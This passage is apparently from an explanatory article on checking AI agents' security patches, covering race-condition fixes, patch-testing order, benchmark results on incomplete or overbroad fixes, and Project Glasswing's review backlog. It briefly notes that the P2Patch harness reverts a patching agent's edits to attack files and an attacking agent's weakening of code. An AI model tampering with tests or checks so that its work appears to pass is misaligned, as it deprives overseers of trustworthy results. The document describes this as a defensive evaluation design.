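If two requests using the same link arrive together, both can read `link.used` before either reaches `mark_used`, and both succeed. Using the link twice in a row won't reveal this bug, because the second use fails as it should. Even a test that sends both requests at once may miss it. If the requests overlap this way in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have only about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of revealing the bug. Making the test copy pause just before `set_password` is better, because both requests then get past the check every time.

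The repair is to claim the link first, with a single database command:

```sql
UPDATE links SET used = TRUE
WHERE token_hash = ? AND used = FALSE AND expires > ?
```

The database runs the two updates one after the other, so only one changes a row. The program sets the new password for a request only if that request's update changed a row. The bug does limited harm here, because both requests need the secret link, but the same mistake in a shop could let a customer spend a gift card twice.

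After the repair, the team reruns all the tests on a copy of the site. It should also try a related case that the agent hasn't seen, such as requesting a new link while a reset is in progress.

Some requirements still have to be checked by reading the code. If the agent generated the token with Python's `random` module, every test would pass, but an attacker who collected enough of that module's output could predict later tokens. Python's `secrets` module is designed for generating secure tokens. A second model can look for such problems if given the rules and the patch. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that fixing them all leads to needless code. It recommends asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

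A developer then reads the patch and decides whether to merge it. It is ready if every test gives the required result, there is a reason for each changed file, and the developer can explain how the code enforces each rule. If the agent has failed to fix the same problem twice, Anthropic advises starting a new session with a better prompt, because the old session is full of failed attempts.

### Checking a vulnerability fix

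When an agent fixes a known vulnerability, the checks follow a different order:

1. Run the attack on the original program and confirm that it works.
2. Apply the patch.
3. Run the same attack again and confirm that it fails.
4. Try variants of the attack.
5. Rerun the functional tests.

If an attack didn't work before the patch, its failure afterward is no evidence that the patch works. The attack can also fail for an unrelated reason, such as the patched program no longer compiling. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore records three possible results: the attack works, the program blocks it, or the run is inconclusive. Timeouts and failed builds count as inconclusive, and a patch gets no credit for them. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a further check, removing the patch to confirm that the attack works again. All 23 patches in its small trial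 passed, but the researchers took the results from the agent's own transcript and didn't rerun the attacks.

Iranmanesh and colleagues use a real example to show why variants are necessary. The Java library plexus-utils had the same path traversal flaw as the zip importer, and in 2016 its developers added a check that each file's path starts with the intended folder's path. This is the `startswith` mistake, so an archive could still write to a folder called `target_EVIL` next to the intended `target`. The developers corrected the check more than nine years later.

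P2Patch uses two agents to look for such gaps. One builds a working attack, the other patches the program, and the first then attacks the patched version. The final patch must block every attack that succeeded earlier. A separate program, rather than either agent, runs the attacks and judges the results. It also undoes any changes the patching agent makes to the attack files and any changes the attacking agent makes to weaken the code.

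In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent found a new way in after the patch had blocked the original attack. The system didn't check how much the new attacks differed from the original, so some may have been minor variations. All the runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger model might write better patches, but it would also be better at attacking them.

To measure the benefit, people wrote other attacks that the agents never saw. Of the attacks that the developers' official fix blocks, patches made in a single pass blocked an average of 78.1%, and P2Patch's patches blocked 84.7%. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which is very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

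### Fixes that stop the attack and are still wrong

Stronger models also produce many incomplete fixes. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the known attack in 97.2% of tasks, but only 81.7% of its patches also stopped related attacks generated by fuzzing. Only 59.2% passed every check, including checks that harmless inputs still gave the right results. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share passing every check to only 61.5%.

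One example, from an earlier benchmark, is a bug in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into an array. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes didn't. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and crashed. The agent added a check for an array where the crash occurred, which stopped the attack but didn't fix the compiler. Similar calls elsewhere could still crash, and if the first argument happened to be an array, the program would continue with the wrong arguments and report no error.

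This kind of local check was the most common failure, accounting for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the known attack but failed later. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose proper fix is away from the crash, so the rate is probably lower for vulnerabilities in general. But manual inspection found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed all of the study's checks still left part of the underlying problem unfixed.

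Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, got a similar result without selecting for this. They tested patches for 112 bugs using the tests that developers had added with their own fixes. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the attack in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. In one case, PHP's `range()` function crashed when a program passed it a number and an empty list. A patch that rejects all mixed types stops the crash, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept. The project's older tests didn't catch this. Some of the developers' tests may be stricter than necessary, as in SWE-bench, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the fix is bad.

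Overly broad fixes can immediately cause problems for users. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes a flaw that let attackers bypass login by exploiting cached login results. The model's patch stopped the attack but removed the password from the cache lookup, which broke normal logins. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), an agent blocked dangerous database commands by searching for keywords, and so rejected harmless queries that contained the name "attach". A team finds these mistakes by rerunning functional tests, provided the tests cover the behaviour around the flaw.

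Agents' fixes can be good enough to use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. It also describes a pipeline whose approved fixes developers rarely had to undo. That is encouraging, but if a fix left a variant of the attack open, developers would have no reason to undo it until someone found the variant.

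### When people can't check fast enough

According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), expert review is usually a reliable way to judge a fix, but it takes too much work for today's backlogs. The public records of Project Glasswing show how large a backlog can get. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in important software with its Mythos models. Anthropic gives these totals for open-source projects as of November 2, 2026:

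| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, some of them without outside review.

Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck, and the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the findings. Patching is also slow. Since the May 22 totals, which Openwall (2026) quotes from the same dashboard, maintainers have received about 149 reports per week and patched about 23. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if no new reports arrived. The pace may improve, since many of the reports are recent, and some will turn out not to need a patch.

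The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. These figures come from Anthropic's detailed ledger, which identifies a flaw only after the period for keeping it private has ended. That probably explains most of the difference from the 629 fixes on the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 fixes on the dashboard in September, so fixing hasn't stalled. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Companies with paid security staff may be coping better than volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

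Other parts of the criticism hold up better. The ledger includes 1,654 duplicates. The firms confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

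In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves, which gets around the shortage of reviewers at the security firms. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of the widely used data transfer program curl, had gone through 34 reports by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and six were real but minor.

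A company scanning its own code should expect the same problem on a smaller scale. If its engineers can properly check five reports a week, an agent that produces fifty mostly creates a backlog. Asking the agent for a working attack with each report would help, because engineers could then discard many false reports without reading much code.

### Whether some work should stay with people

The case for holding work back from agents is that they are worst at some of the things that are hardest to test. They almost never prevented information exposure in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, and a flaw in cryptography can pass every functional test. OWASP doesn't ban agents from writing such code, but it wants a person to write the tests and take responsibility for the result. Anthropic is also cautious with its own product, which proposes fixes for people to review and doesn't apply them itself,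 according to its *Claude Security*.

People can also get security work wrong. Iranmanesh and colleagues studied 101 vulnerabilities and, for 40 of them, found attacks that still worked after the official fix. Most of these gaps are the researchers' own findings, but the projects later closed 14 of them, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix. P2Patch's patches blocked an average of 62.5% of the attacks that the official fixes had missed. Waiting for a person is also risky when thousands of known flaws have no patch, since attackers can use AI to find them too.

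Both sides need a study that gives people and agents the same security tasks and the same reviews, and nobody has run one. Until someone does, the better guide is whether a team can recognise a wrong result without relying on the agent. A team can reasonably delegate a parser if it has a good fuzzer and an older version to compare against, even though a mistake could be serious. It can also delegate the password-reset page once someone has written the rules. A new encryption scheme is a poor choice because few teams could tell a sound one from a broken one. So is an access policy that nobody has agreed on, because the agent would be deciding for the company.

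If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a patch that blocks the known attack may be worth installing within the hour, even if there is a substantial chance that it is incomplete. Switching off the affected feature is safer if customers can manage without it. Either way, the team has to try variants of the attack, and it should keep the vulnerability report open until it has.
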